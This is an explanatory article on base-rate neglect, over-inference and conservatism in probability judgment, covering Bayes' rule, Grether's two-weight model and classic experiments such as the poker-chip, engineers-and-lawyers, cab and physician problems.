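# Base-rate neglect and over-inference: giving a signal too much weight relative to prior probabilities

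## Prior probabilities, signals and Bayes' rule

Base-rate neglect and over-inference are errors in revising a belief after learning something new. In base-rate neglect, people give too little weight to what was probable beforehand. In over-inference, they treat the new information as stronger evidence than it is. Either error can make people revise a belief too much, and the final belief alone often isn't enough to tell which error they made. In the 1960s, before documenting these errors, psychologists documented the opposite one, conservatism, in which people revise their beliefs too little.

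Bayes' rule is the standard for calling any of these an error. It is a theorem of probability theory that determines how far new information should move a belief. The prior probability of a hypothesis, or prior, is its probability before the new information arrives. When the prior is a known frequency in a population, such as the share of adults who have a certain disease, it is usually called the base rate. A signal is a piece of new information whose probability depends on which hypothesis is true. A positive medical test is a signal because sick people test positive more often than healthy people do. The likelihood ratio, which measures a signal's strength, is how many times more probable the signal is under one hypothesis than under the other. A signal with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish the two hypotheses. The posterior probability, or posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis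 after the signal arrives.

### The rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so a probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and 20% to odds of 1 to 4. The rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for rival hypotheses A and B and a signal S:

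p(A|S) / p(B|S) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [p(S|A) / p(S|B)]

Here p(A|S) is the probability of A given S. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. p(A|S) equals p(S|A) × p(A) divided by p(S), the overall probability of the signal. The same formula holds with B in place of A, and dividing the expression for A by the one for B cancels p(S). Odds of x to y correspond to a probability of x / (x + y).

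Suppose someone picks a bag at random from a store where one bag in five is red and the rest are blue. You cannot see the bag, but a test that identifies either colour correctly 75% of the time gives the result "red". How probable is it that the bag is red?

The prior odds of red are 1 to 4. A "red" result has a probability of 75% if the bag is red and 25% if it is blue, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7, about 43%. Counting bags gives the same answer. Among 100 bags, 20 are red and 80 are blue. The test gives "red" for 15 of the red bags and, wrongly, for 20 of the blue ones, so 15 of the 35 bags with a "red" result are red.

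So the bag is still more likely to be blue, even though the test is fairly good and came out "red". Many people find this hard to accept and want to say that the probability of red is 75%, but they are leaving out the prior. The test gets colours right 75% of the time, and that would be the correct posterior only if half the bags in the store were red.

Further signals change the odds in the same way, provided that their errors are independent. A second "red" result multiplies the odds by 3 again, giving 9 to 4, or 69%. A third gives 27 to 4, or 87%. Individually weak signals therefore add up faster than most people expect.

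### Conservatism

Conservatism means updating less than Bayes' rule requires, which leaves too much weight on the prior. In the bag example, a conservative person who starts at 20% and hears of the "red" result might go up only to 30%.

The evidence comes mainly from Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his students. In the early 1960s they worked under contract to the US Air Force, which wanted to know how well commanders draw conclusions from uncertain reports. Researchers at the time generally assumed that people handle information well, but according to *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), they had almost no data on the matter. In Edwards's first experiment, participants watched points accumulate on a display resembling a radar screen and divided their belief among four hypotheses about where the points came from. Their answers stayed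 much too close to the middle, and nobody came near the certainty that the data justified.

Perhaps the task was too complicated, so Edwards and his student Lawrence Phillips looked for the simplest one that still required people to revise a belief, and settled on bags of poker chips. They used ten bookbags of 100 chips each. Some bags held mostly red chips and the others mostly blue, by 60 to 40 in half of the trials and 70 to 30 in the other half. The experimenter told each participant these proportions and the number of bags of each type, picked a bag at random, and drew 20 chips from it, putting each one back before the next draw. After every chip, the participant estimated the probability that the bag was mostly red and the probability that it was mostly blue. Five undergraduates each went through 24 such sequences and never learned whether they had been right.

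Under Bayes' rule, this task reduces to counting chips. With 70-30 bags, a red chip is 7/3 times as probable from a mostly red bag as from a mostly blue one. A blue chip has the inverse ratio, 3/7, so it cancels one red chip. Only the surplus of one colour over the other matters, and each surplus chip multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly that colour by 7/3, or about 2.33.

The participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but by far too little. Where the Bayesian posterior was above 99.9%, they gave estimates between 80% and 90%. Phillips and Edwards also worked out what the bags would have had to contain for each participant's answers to be correct. One participant's answers about 70-30 bags would have been correct for bags somewhere between 51-49 and 55-45, so a chip that should have multiplied the odds by 2.33 multiplied them by something between 1.04 and 1.22. There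 were only five participants, all students, but four of them were very consistent from one sequence to the next, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Raising the likelihood ratio to a power below one before applying Bayes' rule reproduced the answers well, although Phillips and Edwards thought this too crude to be a plausible account of how the participants reasoned.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, reported three experiments in which they varied the priors, the amount and strength of the data, the payment for accuracy and how participants gave their answers. Participants were usually conservative. The degree of conservatism did not depend on the priors or the amount of data, but the error shrank as each chip became less informative.

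Edwards published what is now the standard illustration in 1968. Two urns each hold a vast number of chips, 70% red in one and 70% blue in the other. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, Benjamin's (2018) survey of the field for economists, reports that most people intuitively put the chance that this is the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%. The draw has four more red chips than blue, so the odds are (7/3)^4, about 30 to 1, and the correct answer is 97%. An answer of 70% would be correct if there were only one more red chip than blue.

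Summarizing the research in *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards (1968) wrote that opinion change is orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule gives, "but it is insufficient in amount". As a first approximation, he estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should.

He mostly blamed misaggregation, his term for understanding what each chip means on its own but combining the chips badly. A rival explanation was that people avoid the ends of the probability scale, since an estimate of 99% leaves little room for more evidence. Mary Ann Price Swain and Edwards tested this with 15 students and 70-30 bags. One group showed their probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, and its members moved between 14% and 31% as far as they should have, measured on a logarithmic scale of odds. Two other groups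 gave odds, which have no upper limit, and their group figures were 31% and 35%. The limits of the probability scale therefore account for much less than half of the error.

Later experiments support the general finding. Benjamin collected 16 papers that used problems of this type and selected the cases where both hypotheses were equally probable at the start. On the logarithmic scale, participants' beliefs moved on average about 20% as far as they should have, or 38% in the experiments that paid for accuracy. When participants saw only one signal, the average was 70%.

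Edwards knew from the start that conservatism has limits. His 1965 report includes an experiment with evidence so weak that the correct posterior hardly differed from the prior, and there the participants' estimates were usually too extreme. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, Winkler and Murphy (1973) asked whether conservatism might be a product of the laboratory. Outside it, pieces of information often overlap. If two newspapers rely on the same informant, for example, the second report is worth less than the first. Sources can also be unreliable, and circumstances can change while the evidence comes in. A person who is used to such conditions and is just as cautious with a bag of poker chips will look conservative. This is a reasonable guess about the cause, but it doesn't change the finding that people told exactly how the chips were drawn still revised their estimates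 too little.

### The opposite finding

In the early 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, described two decks of cards to people. In one, two thirds of the cards were marked X and one third O, and in the other the proportions were reversed. They gave different groups different samples and asked how likely it was that the sample came from the first deck. For four X's and two O's, the Bayesian answer is 80%, and the median answer was 68%. For eight and four, the Bayesian answer is 94%, and the median was 70%. For forty and twenty, the Bayesian answer is 99.9999%, and the median was again 70%. The median was also 70% when five sixths of the cards in each deck were marked alike.

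These answers are too low, as Edwards would have predicted, but they are also insensitive to factors that should matter a great deal. People appeared to be reporting the share of X's in the sample. Edwards had thought that people follow Bayes' rule but revise their beliefs too little. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that man "is not Bayesian at all". In their view, people judge by representativeness, or how closely the sample resembles each of its possible sources.

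Resemblance does not depend on how common each source is, so people who judge probability by resemblance tend to leave out the prior. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, reported several studies in which people judged this way, "with little or no regard for" prior probability. In the best known, people who read a short personality sketch of a man gave nearly the same probability that he was an engineer whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group he came from.

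The two bodies of work look hard to reconcile. Given the bag with the "red" result, the kind of person Edwards described ends up below 43% because they give the prior too much weight. The kind of person Kahneman and Tversky described ends up at or near 75% because they ignore the prior. Both groups of researchers ran careful experiments and compared their participants' answers with Bayes' rule.

For a long time few people tried to settle the matter, partly because the two literatures became disconnected. According to Benjamin, psychologists after 1973 mostly replaced poker-chip experiments with verbal scenarios like those Kahneman and Tversky used. The economist David Grether returned to drawing from containers in the first economic experiments on the question, published in 1980, but his article does not mention the earlier work in psychology. Grether told Benjamin that his drafts had cited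 that work and that he remembered a referee asking him to remove the references.

The experiments also differed in their priors. In most of the urn problems, both hypotheses were equally probable at the start. Multiplying by prior odds of 1 to 1 changes nothing, so a person who ignores the prior gets the same answer as one who uses it correctly. Phillips and Edwards varied the prior in their ten-bag experiment, but only between 30% and 70%. With 70-30 bags, a prior of 70% changes the odds exactly as much as drawing one chip, and the participants saw twenty chips.

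## Neglecting the prior and over-reading the signal are different errors

If someone hears that the test came out red and puts the chance of a red bag at 60% instead of 43%, the answer alone doesn't show whether they neglected the prior or over-read the test. To study the errors separately, researchers need a model of belief revision with a parameter for each. Many economists use one that goes back to Grether's *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (1980).

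### A weight for the signal and a weight for the prior

The formula takes Bayes' rule in odds form and raises each part to a power:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

Grether stated it as a regression equation, and Benjamin writes out the underlying formula. The power c is the weight on the signal, and the power d is the weight on the prior. If both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. A power between 0 and 1 pulls odds towards 1 to 1, so the information counts for less than it should. A power above 1 pushes odds further from 1 to 1. A power of 0 turns any odds into 1 to 1, which discards the information.

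Base-rate neglect means that d, the weight on the prior, is below 1, and complete neglect means that d is 0. Over-inference means that c, the weight on the signal, is above 1, and under-inference means that c is below 1. A d above 1 has no accepted name because experimenters rarely observe it. Overreaction describes the result: a person overreacts if their belief ends up too far towards what the signal favours, whichever weight is wrong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) make the same distinction in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, treating base-rate neglect as a separate force that can make people react too strongly without over-inferring.

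In the bag example the likelihood ratio is 3 and the prior odds are 1 to 4. Different weights then give these answers:

| Signal weight c | Prior weight d | Odds of red | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (Bayes' rule) | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 5.2 × 0.25 = 1.3 | 56.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.73 × 0.25 = 0.43 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.73 × 0.5 = 0.87 | 46% |

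Base-rate neglect and over-inference produce much the same answer here, although the mistakes have nothing in common. Under-inference alone gives 30%, a conservative answer.

The last row of the table matters most for Edwards's dispute with Kahneman and Tversky. The person in that row takes the test to be much weaker than it is but still ends up above 43%, because they also neglect the prior. They under-infer and overreact at once. One person can have both weights below 1, and Benjamin concludes from his review that people on average do. The evidence for conservatism is therefore compatible with the evidence for base-rate neglect.

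Someone who discounts the signal and the prior equally still gets the wrong answer, though people sometimes talk as if only the balance between the two weights mattered. With c and d both at 0.5, the answer is the square root of the correct odds, which is always closer to evens. In Edwards's urn problem, the correct odds of about 30 to 1 would become 5.4 to 1, or 84% instead of 97%.

### Estimating the two weights

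A single answer can't identify both weights. An answer of 60% fits c = 1 with d = 0.5, c = 1.63 with d = 1, and many other combinations equally well. Asking the same person a second question can separate the weights if one of them has no effect on the answer.

Suppose the store holds equal numbers of red and blue bags. Prior odds of 1 to 1 stay the same whatever d is, so the person who neglected the prior correctly answers 75%, while the person who over-read the test answers 86%. With a 50-50 prior, then, only c can make a belief too strong. This is why Augenblick and colleagues used equally likely alternatives in their first card experiment and varied the prior only in a follow-up.

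The reverse check uses an uninformative signal, such as a test that gives "red" equally often for bags of either colour. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so c has no effect. Anyone with a d of 1 stays at the prior of 20%, however badly they misjudge informative signals, while someone with a d of 0.5 moves up to 33%.

Experimenters usually vary both things and estimate the weights together. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

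ln(posterior odds) = c × ln(likelihood ratio) + d × ln(prior odds)

The experimenter knows both quantities on the right side of the equation and gets the one on the left from the participant's answer. With enough problems, a linear regression with a constant and an error term finds the c and d that best fit the answers, provided the priors and signals vary independently. Grether's 1980 experiment used prior probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 and samples of six draws. But his participants only guessed which container the sample came from, so he had to fit a version of the equation for two-option choices, whose coefficients are hard to read as values of c and d. Later experimenters mostly asked for probabilities.

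Careless answers can distort the results. In *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic* (Grether, 1992), participants watched draws from bingo cages, and some earned money for accuracy. Without the money, the number of nonsensical answers tripled. Grether recommended statistical methods that a few wild answers can't distort. The problem is worse when answers are converted to log odds, because 99.9% becomes an extreme value and 100% has no finite value.

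A larger danger is to allow for only one of the errors. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, show this with a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. Participants had to judge whether a spun coin was biased 60-40 towards heads or 60-40 towards tails. They learned the prior probability of a heads bias and the number of heads in ten spins. Six heads have a likelihood ratio of 2.25. When the prior was 50%, the median answer after six heads was 60%, as if the ratio were only 1.5. When the prior was 10%, the median answer was 45%, against a correct 20%. A researcher who assumed that participants used the prior correctly would calculate from the 45% that they took six heads to have a ratio of 7.4, and would report large over-inference. But the 50% condition shows that participants under-read six heads, so the excess at a 10% prior must come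 from neglecting the prior.

Under-inference can also distort estimates of how much people use the prior. After eight heads with a prior of 33%, the median answer was 77%. If we assume participants read the eight heads correctly, their d is 1.77, and they seem to rely on the prior far too much. Correcting for under-inference, based on the 50-50 condition, reduces d to 0.26. With a prior of 67%, the uncorrected d is −1.27, which would mean that participants treated a prior in favour of heads as a reason to expect tails. The corrected d is 0.24. Benjamin and colleagues warn against taking the exact values seriously because they rest on medians without standard errors, but the size of the change is still instructive.

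Psychologists in the 1960s used a measure with this defect, the "accuracy ratio", which divides the logarithm of a participant's posterior odds by the logarithm of the correct odds. With a 50-50 prior the ratio equals c, but with any other prior it mixes c and d. Suppose 80% of the bags in a store are red, the test result is "red", and a person gives the test the correct weight but has a d of 0.5. Their posterior odds are 6 to 1, while the correct odds are 12 to 1. Their accuracy ratio is 0.72, which classifies them as conservative even though their only error is neglecting the prior.

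Both weights summarise behaviour. Benjamin does not treat them as fixed traits, because c in particular changes with the problem and tends to be lower for larger samples. An estimate is therefore an average over the problems the experimenter chose.

### When neglect makes people too cautious

In most well-known examples of base-rate neglect, the signal goes against the prior, but in the store with 80% red bags the two agree. The prior odds of red are 4 to 1, and a "red" result multiplies them by 3, so the correct posterior is 12 to 1, or 92%. Someone who neglects the prior completely answers 75%, which means that evidence for red has made them less confident of red than the 80% they started with.

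Partial neglect can have the same effect. A supporting signal lowers belief whenever its likelihood ratio is smaller than the prior odds raised to the power 1 − d. When d is 0.5, that threshold is the square root of the prior odds. At a prior of 80% the threshold is 2, so the "red" result, with its ratio of 3, still raises belief, though only to 86%. At 95% the prior odds are 19 to 1 and the threshold is about 4.4, so the same result lowers belief to 93%. Benjamin and colleagues prove that for any d below 1, any supporting signal short of proof lowers belief if the prior is strong enough. Likewise, if a person already thinks a hypothesis more probable than its rival, a weak enough supporting signal reduces their confidence in it.

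Under-inference cannot make belief fall after a supporting signal. If c is positive, the signal still multiplies the odds by more than 1, even if only slightly. So within Grether's formula, such a fall is a sign of neglected priors.

There is little direct evidence of such falls. In Griffin and Tversky's experiment, participants who started from a 90% prior in favour of a heads bias gave that bias a median probability of 70% after six heads in ten spins and 85% after seven, although both results favour heads. Benjamin and colleagues also cite a problem that the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1980. Eight urns in ten held 75% blue beads and the other two held 25%, and a draw of four beads from a random urn gave three blue. The correct probability of a mostly blue urn is 97%. The most common answer, from 14 of 54 participants, was 75%, below the base rate of 80%. This second case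 is weaker evidence, because 75% was also the share of blue beads in both the sample and the likelier urn, and some participants may simply have repeated the number.

Since signals agree with the prior more often than not, neglect makes beliefs too moderate on average. Benjamin and colleagues use a medical example in which a disease affects 5% of the people who take a test, and the test is right 90% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 32%, but a person who completely neglects the prior says 90%, which is the familiar error. However, 86% of results are negative. After a negative result, the probability of being healthy is above 99%, while the same person says 90%, which is lower than the 95% they started with.

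A common measure of uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. Before the test it is 0.048. Averaged over positive and negative results, the Bayesian's uncertainty falls to 0.036, while the neglecter's rises to 0.09. The neglecter's belief also moves much more, with an average squared change of about 0.10, against 0.012 for the Bayesian. So base-rate neglect makes beliefs move too much and also leaves them, on average, too close to 50%.

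### Signals that arrive one after another

So far each person has received one signal and revised once. Benjamin and colleagues extend the model to a series of signals with one further assumption: after each signal, the person's posterior becomes the prior for the next one. They set c to 1, so that people read every signal correctly, and keep d below 1. In logarithms the rule is short:

new log odds = d × old log odds + ln(likelihood ratio of the new signal)

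A signal counts in full when it arrives. It then becomes part of the prior, so the person multiplies its contribution by d each time a new signal comes. After k further signals, its contribution is d^k times its original size. With a d of 0.5, a signal from five signals ago counts for one thirty-second of its proper weight. The starting prior fades in the same way.

The table compares a Bayesian with a person whose d is 0.5 when independent tests keep giving "red" in the original store, where 20% of bags are red. That person either revises after every test or waits and treats all the results as one batch.

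| "Red" results | Bayes' rule | d = 0.5, one at a time | d = 0.5, one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| 3 | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| 4 | 95% | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The person who revises after each test has a higher belief than the Bayesian after each of the first two results and a lower one from the third. After that their belief hardly changes. It approaches 90% but never passes it, however many "red" results follow, because the weights on the signals (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) add up to 2. An endless run of red results therefore counts as only two signals, and two signals with a likelihood ratio of 3 give odds of 9 to 1. If the person had begun at 99%, the same run would have lowered their belief towards 90%. In general, the long-run ceiling on the log odds is L / (1 − d), where d is the weight on the prior at each revision and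 L is the logarithm of the strongest likelihood ratio that any single signal can have.

Belief near the ceiling is also fragile. After a long run of "red" results, one "blue" takes this person from 90% to 50%, and a second takes them to 25%. Neither would much change the belief of a Bayesian who had seen ten "red" results. Tests of a red bag give "blue" a quarter of the time, so this person's belief keeps swinging for as long as results arrive, whereas the Bayesian eventually learns the colour with near certainty.

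How much this matters in practice depends on d. Experiments that give participants signals one at a time yield an average d of about 0.88 in Benjamin's review, nearer to 1 than the estimates from single samples. At 0.88, an endless run counts for a little over eight signals. The ceiling is then above 99.9% if each signal is right 75% of the time, which few people would notice, but only 84% if each is right 55% of the time. The failure to learn should therefore be most visible where people receive many weak signals over time.

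The batch column of the table shows that the grouping of signals affects the final belief of someone who neglects priors, though it makes no difference to a Bayesian. Signals within a batch count in full, and only the prior loses weight, so applying the model requires knowing when people revise their beliefs. Benjamin found two papers that tested the effect of grouping directly. In one, participants who updated after each of ten signals ended with different beliefs from those who saw the same ten signals in groups of two or five. In the other, splitting a sample into two parts also changed the final belief. These results are evidence against the idea that people return to their original prior each time and add up all the evidence afresh. They don't establish that each posterior becomes the next prior, and Benjamin and colleagues know of no direct test of that assumption. People might, for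 instance, collect information passively and revise only when they have a decision to make.

Grether's 1992 paper had already built the assumption into a regression that used each participant's previous answer in place of the prior odds. Such estimates are weaker because a previous answer is a noisy record of what the participant believed and already reflects that participant's own c and d. Benjamin names two teams that corrected for this, and both got results close to the uncorrected ones.

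Benjamin and colleagues make several other assumptions:

- People discount every prior belief in the same way, whether it comes from a population frequency or from their own earlier revisions. As an alternative, the authors work out a version in which the original prior keeps its full weight and only past signals fade. Most of their conclusions survive.
- Neglect is not forgetting. Suppose a person asks five employees, one by one, whether they agree with their manager, and wants to know whether most of them do. On hearing the third "yes" they become certain, which requires them to remember the first two.
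- Revising is what triggers the neglect. No signal leaves belief where it was, but a worthless signal moves it towards the middle. The evidence here is mixed. In one bead-drawing experiment, mean belief slipped from 69.9% to 66.9% after a "sample" that contained no beads at all, but a later team that used other kinds of uninformative samples saw no such drift. The authors say that in their applications they "evade (rather than solve)" the question of what counts as a signal.
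- People expect to revise correctly in future. The authors adopt this without data, by analogy with similar errors.

The answer also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose that half the blue bags in the store are navy and half are sky blue, and that the test gives "red" for 25% of either kind. Someone who neglects priors completely and thinks only of red and blue will put the probability of red at 75%. If they think of red, navy and sky blue instead, they will put it at 60%. Benjamin and colleagues accept this as realistic, though it makes the model harder to apply, because a researcher must know which possibilities people have in mind.

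### Forecasts, purchases and reputations

Most of the economic results follow from the fading of old signals. Suppose a person watching a coin thinks its probability of heads might be 75%, 50% or 25%, and knows that the tosses are independent. With complete neglect, they put the chance of another head at 58% after a head and 42% after a tail. Their forecasts move because they keep changing their opinion of the coin, but an observer would conclude that they believe in streaks. Sports fans and investors might make forecasts of this kind, and Benjamin and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two explanations apart. Someone who believes in streaks expects a good run to continue only for a while, so their forecast for the distant future barely moves. Someone who neglects priors decides after a good run that the team or the market is permanently better, and raises their long-run forecast too. The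 difference is large for share prices, because the value of a share depends mainly on returns far ahead.

When people estimate a fixed quantity from noisy readings, the model predicts that in the long run they correct their estimate by a fraction 1 − d of each surprise. A Bayesian's corrections would shrink as evidence accumulates, but these don't. Economists used to assume such "adaptive expectations" outright, and critics objected that people would change their forecasting rule if the economy changed. People in this model do change their rule when a known policy shifts every reading by a fixed amount. They subtract the shift at once and go on overweighting recent news.

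Base-rate neglect also affects how much information people buy. Suppose someone pays a small fee for each test and plans to decide once they are 95% sure. If their d is 0.5 and the tests are right 75% of the time, their belief can't rise above 90%. They expect to process the next results correctly, so they keep paying and never decide. Benjamin and colleagues call this a learning trap. A lower fee can make it worse by leading people to hold out for greater certainty. Someone aware of their error could avoid the trap by ordering a large batch of tests at once or by not starting.

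A similar oddity arises for a seller who can reveal or hide verifiable news. If customers are Bayesian, the seller publishes all good news, because they would take silence as a bad sign. But if customers already think well of the product, good news may prompt them to revise their beliefs and so neglect their favourable opinion. For example, suppose the news is three times as probable for a good product as for a bad one, and customers have a d of 0.5. Once they are at least 90% confident in the product, the seller can do best by saying nothing, and an equilibrium exists in which every seller stays silent and customers infer nothing from the silence. According to the paper, a rival who wants to lower customers' opinion would break the silence.

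The last application is to firms that can cut corners unobserved. Economists have shown that Bayesian customers eventually identify such a firm from its record, and the firm then permanently loses its reputation. Customers who neglect priors never become sure what kind of firm they are dealing with, so a firm can lose its reputation, rebuild it and exploit it again. If each product reveals only limited information, it may be that no record, good or bad, changes whether customers buy, and then the firm has no reason to maintain quality. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that this could justify quality certification or regulation.

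## Experiments in which people neglect prior probabilities

A researcher can isolate the weight people put on the prior by giving two groups the same signal but different base rates. The signal affects both groups alike, however strong it is and however badly people misread it, so any systematic difference between their answers comes from the base rates. In Grether's formula, the ratio of the two groups' posterior odds equals the ratio of their prior odds, raised to the power d. Kahneman and Tversky used this design in their study of engineers and lawyers.

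### Engineers and lawyers

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. The participants read five descriptions, supposedly picked at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Another 86 people read the same five descriptions but were told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone expected a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's answers. One of the descriptions was of Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

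The prior odds of an engineer were 7 to 3 in one group and 3 to 7 in the other, a ratio of 5.44. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds in the two groups should differ by the same factor for every description, so the experiment can test for base-rate neglect without a measure of how much better this description fits engineers than lawyers. If the group with the lower prior odds gives Jack a 50% chance of being an engineer, the other group should give him about an 84% chance.

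The average answers were 50% and 55%. The difference is statistically significant, so the base rate did have some influence. But the odds differ by a factor of only 1.22, which corresponds to a d of about 0.12. (This is a rough figure, since it comes from averages over five different descriptions.)

Participants used the base rate when they had no description but ignored it when they had an uninformative one, which helps rule out the possibility that they had missed or misunderstood the base rate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man chosen at random and gave no description of him, the median answers in the two groups were 30% and 70%, which is correct. Kahneman and Tversky had also written one of the five descriptions to give no information about the man's profession. Dick was 30, married, childless, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. This description has a likelihood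 ratio of about 1, so the correct answers were again 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups.

In another experiment, people had to supply the base rates themselves. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 graduate students in psychology a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, rather dull young man with a taste for corny puns and little sympathy for other people. The students ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely Tom was to be in each. A second group of 65 people ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each, and a third group of 69 estimated each field's share of all graduate students. The likelihood rankings almost matched the similarity rankings (a correlation of 0.97) and were negatively correlated with the estimated shares (−0.65). More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or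 education, although the third group estimated that computer science had 7% of graduate students and humanities and education had 20%.

A good enough description could justify that ranking, which requires a likelihood ratio of only about 3. But the sketch supposedly came from projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous material. The students' median estimate was that predictions from such tests would name the right field 23% of the time, only slightly more often than always naming the largest field would.

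Kahneman and Tversky then varied how accurate participants expected predictions from the sketches to be. They told 55 participants that students like them predicted correctly from such material in 55% of cases, and told another 50 that the figure was 27%. The second group was less confident in its first choices (56% against 70%), so participants understood that weak evidence should lower their confidence. But the second group's rankings did not move towards the more common fields.

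### The cab problem

Kahneman and Tversky also devised a problem that does not involve personality descriptions. A cab was in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says that the cab was Green, and a court has found that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time under such conditions. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

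Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Green ones "Green", and also 17 of the 85 Blue ones. The probability that a cab the witness calls "Green" really is Green is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) reports 52 people's answers to the cab problem. They estimated the probability that a cab in an accident was blue, given that 15% of the city's cabs were blue and that a witness who was right 80% of the time had identified it as blue. The median answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and 36% of people gave that answer. Only about one in ten gave an answer close to 41%, the probability implied by Bayes' rule. Most participants in Bar-Hillel's studies were applicants to the Hebrew University who were given the problems in their entrance exams, so they had good reason to try.

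An answer of 80% could also be over-inference, because a person who used the base rate correctly would reach 80% by treating the witness as right about 96% of the time. Variations of the problem make this explanation unlikely. Bar-Hillel and other researchers gave about 350 people versions that changed the order of the information, swapped the colours, had the witness name the larger company, or moved the base rate to 50% or 60%. The median and most common answers still matched the witness's reliability. That answer is correct when the base rate is 50%, so people were not reading too much into the witness's report, and only neglect of the base rate explains why they gave the same kind of answer when it was 15%. The evidence is weaker because the witness's reliability was printed in the question, and some participants may just have repeated it.

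People may neglect the prior in a witness problem because they assume that a witness who is right 80% of the time has an 80% chance of being right on this occasion. Bar-Hillel therefore wrote a problem without any testimony. In it, 80% of adults aged 25 to 35 are married and 20% are single, and the percentage of suicides is three times as large among single people. Participants were asked how many of 100 suicides in this age group were single people. The prior odds are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the answer is 43. The median answer from 37 people was 75, which would be right if half the age group were single. She tried 14 versions on about 600 people, and the median never fell below 70.

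Bar-Hillel added a second witness to the cab problem to test whether people can combine two uncertain pieces of information at all. The first witness, right 80% of the time, said "Green", and the second, right 70% of the time, said "Blue". Of 27 participants, 14 put the probability that the cab was Green at 55%, halfway between the 80% implied by the first witness and the 30% implied by the second, and all but one answered between 50% and 60%. When both witnesses said "Green", 24 of 29 answered 75%, again the midpoint. People did combine the testimonies, but they averaged them, which is wrong because two independent witnesses who agree should make a person surer than either would alone. The base rate still had no visible effect on the answers. When it is included, the correct answers are 23% when the witnesses disagree and 62% when they agree.

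In the most striking case in Bar-Hillel's report, participants knew that the signal was worthless. She told them that 80% of adults are "Dreamers", who remember dreaming at least occasionally, that 20% are "Nondreamers", and that people marry completely at random with respect to dreaming. She then asked how likely it is that the husband of Mrs. X, a Nondreamer, is also a Nondreamer. If marriage is random, his wife's classification is irrelevant and the answer is 20%. Bar-Hillel put several versions of this question to 270 people, and the median answer was 50% in every version. In two versions, however, the most common answer was the correct 20%.

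People neglected the base rate much less in some versions of the cab problem. In one, a pumping station has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. A device that is right 80% of the time identifies the second motor as the cause of a breakdown. The numbers are the same as for the cabs, but the median answer of 39 people was 40%, almost exactly the Bayesian 41%. In another version, the witness did not see the cab but heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. The median answer of 35 people was 48%. Across all seven stories of these two kinds, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, although the correct answer was always 41%, so the size of d in verbal problems clearly depends on the story. *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), the published version of the study, attributes the differences to how relevant the base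 rate seems.

### Physicians and the positive test

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked physicians to suppose that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease and that the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease, if you know nothing about their symptoms?

The question leaves out how often the test detects the disease in people who have it. If the test always detects the disease, 1,000 people will include one sick person, who tests positive, and about 50 healthy people who also test positive. The answer is then 1 in 51, or about 2%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the physicians gave this answer and 45% answered 95%.

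The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 20, so a person who reads the test correctly but completely neglects the prior arrives at odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%. Over-inference is very unlikely to explain this answer, because a physician who used the base rate properly would have to believe that a positive result is about 19,000 times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one to reach 95%. But many of the physicians may never have thought about priors and signals at all. They may have read the 5% false positive rate as the share of positive results that are wrong and subtracted it from 100%.

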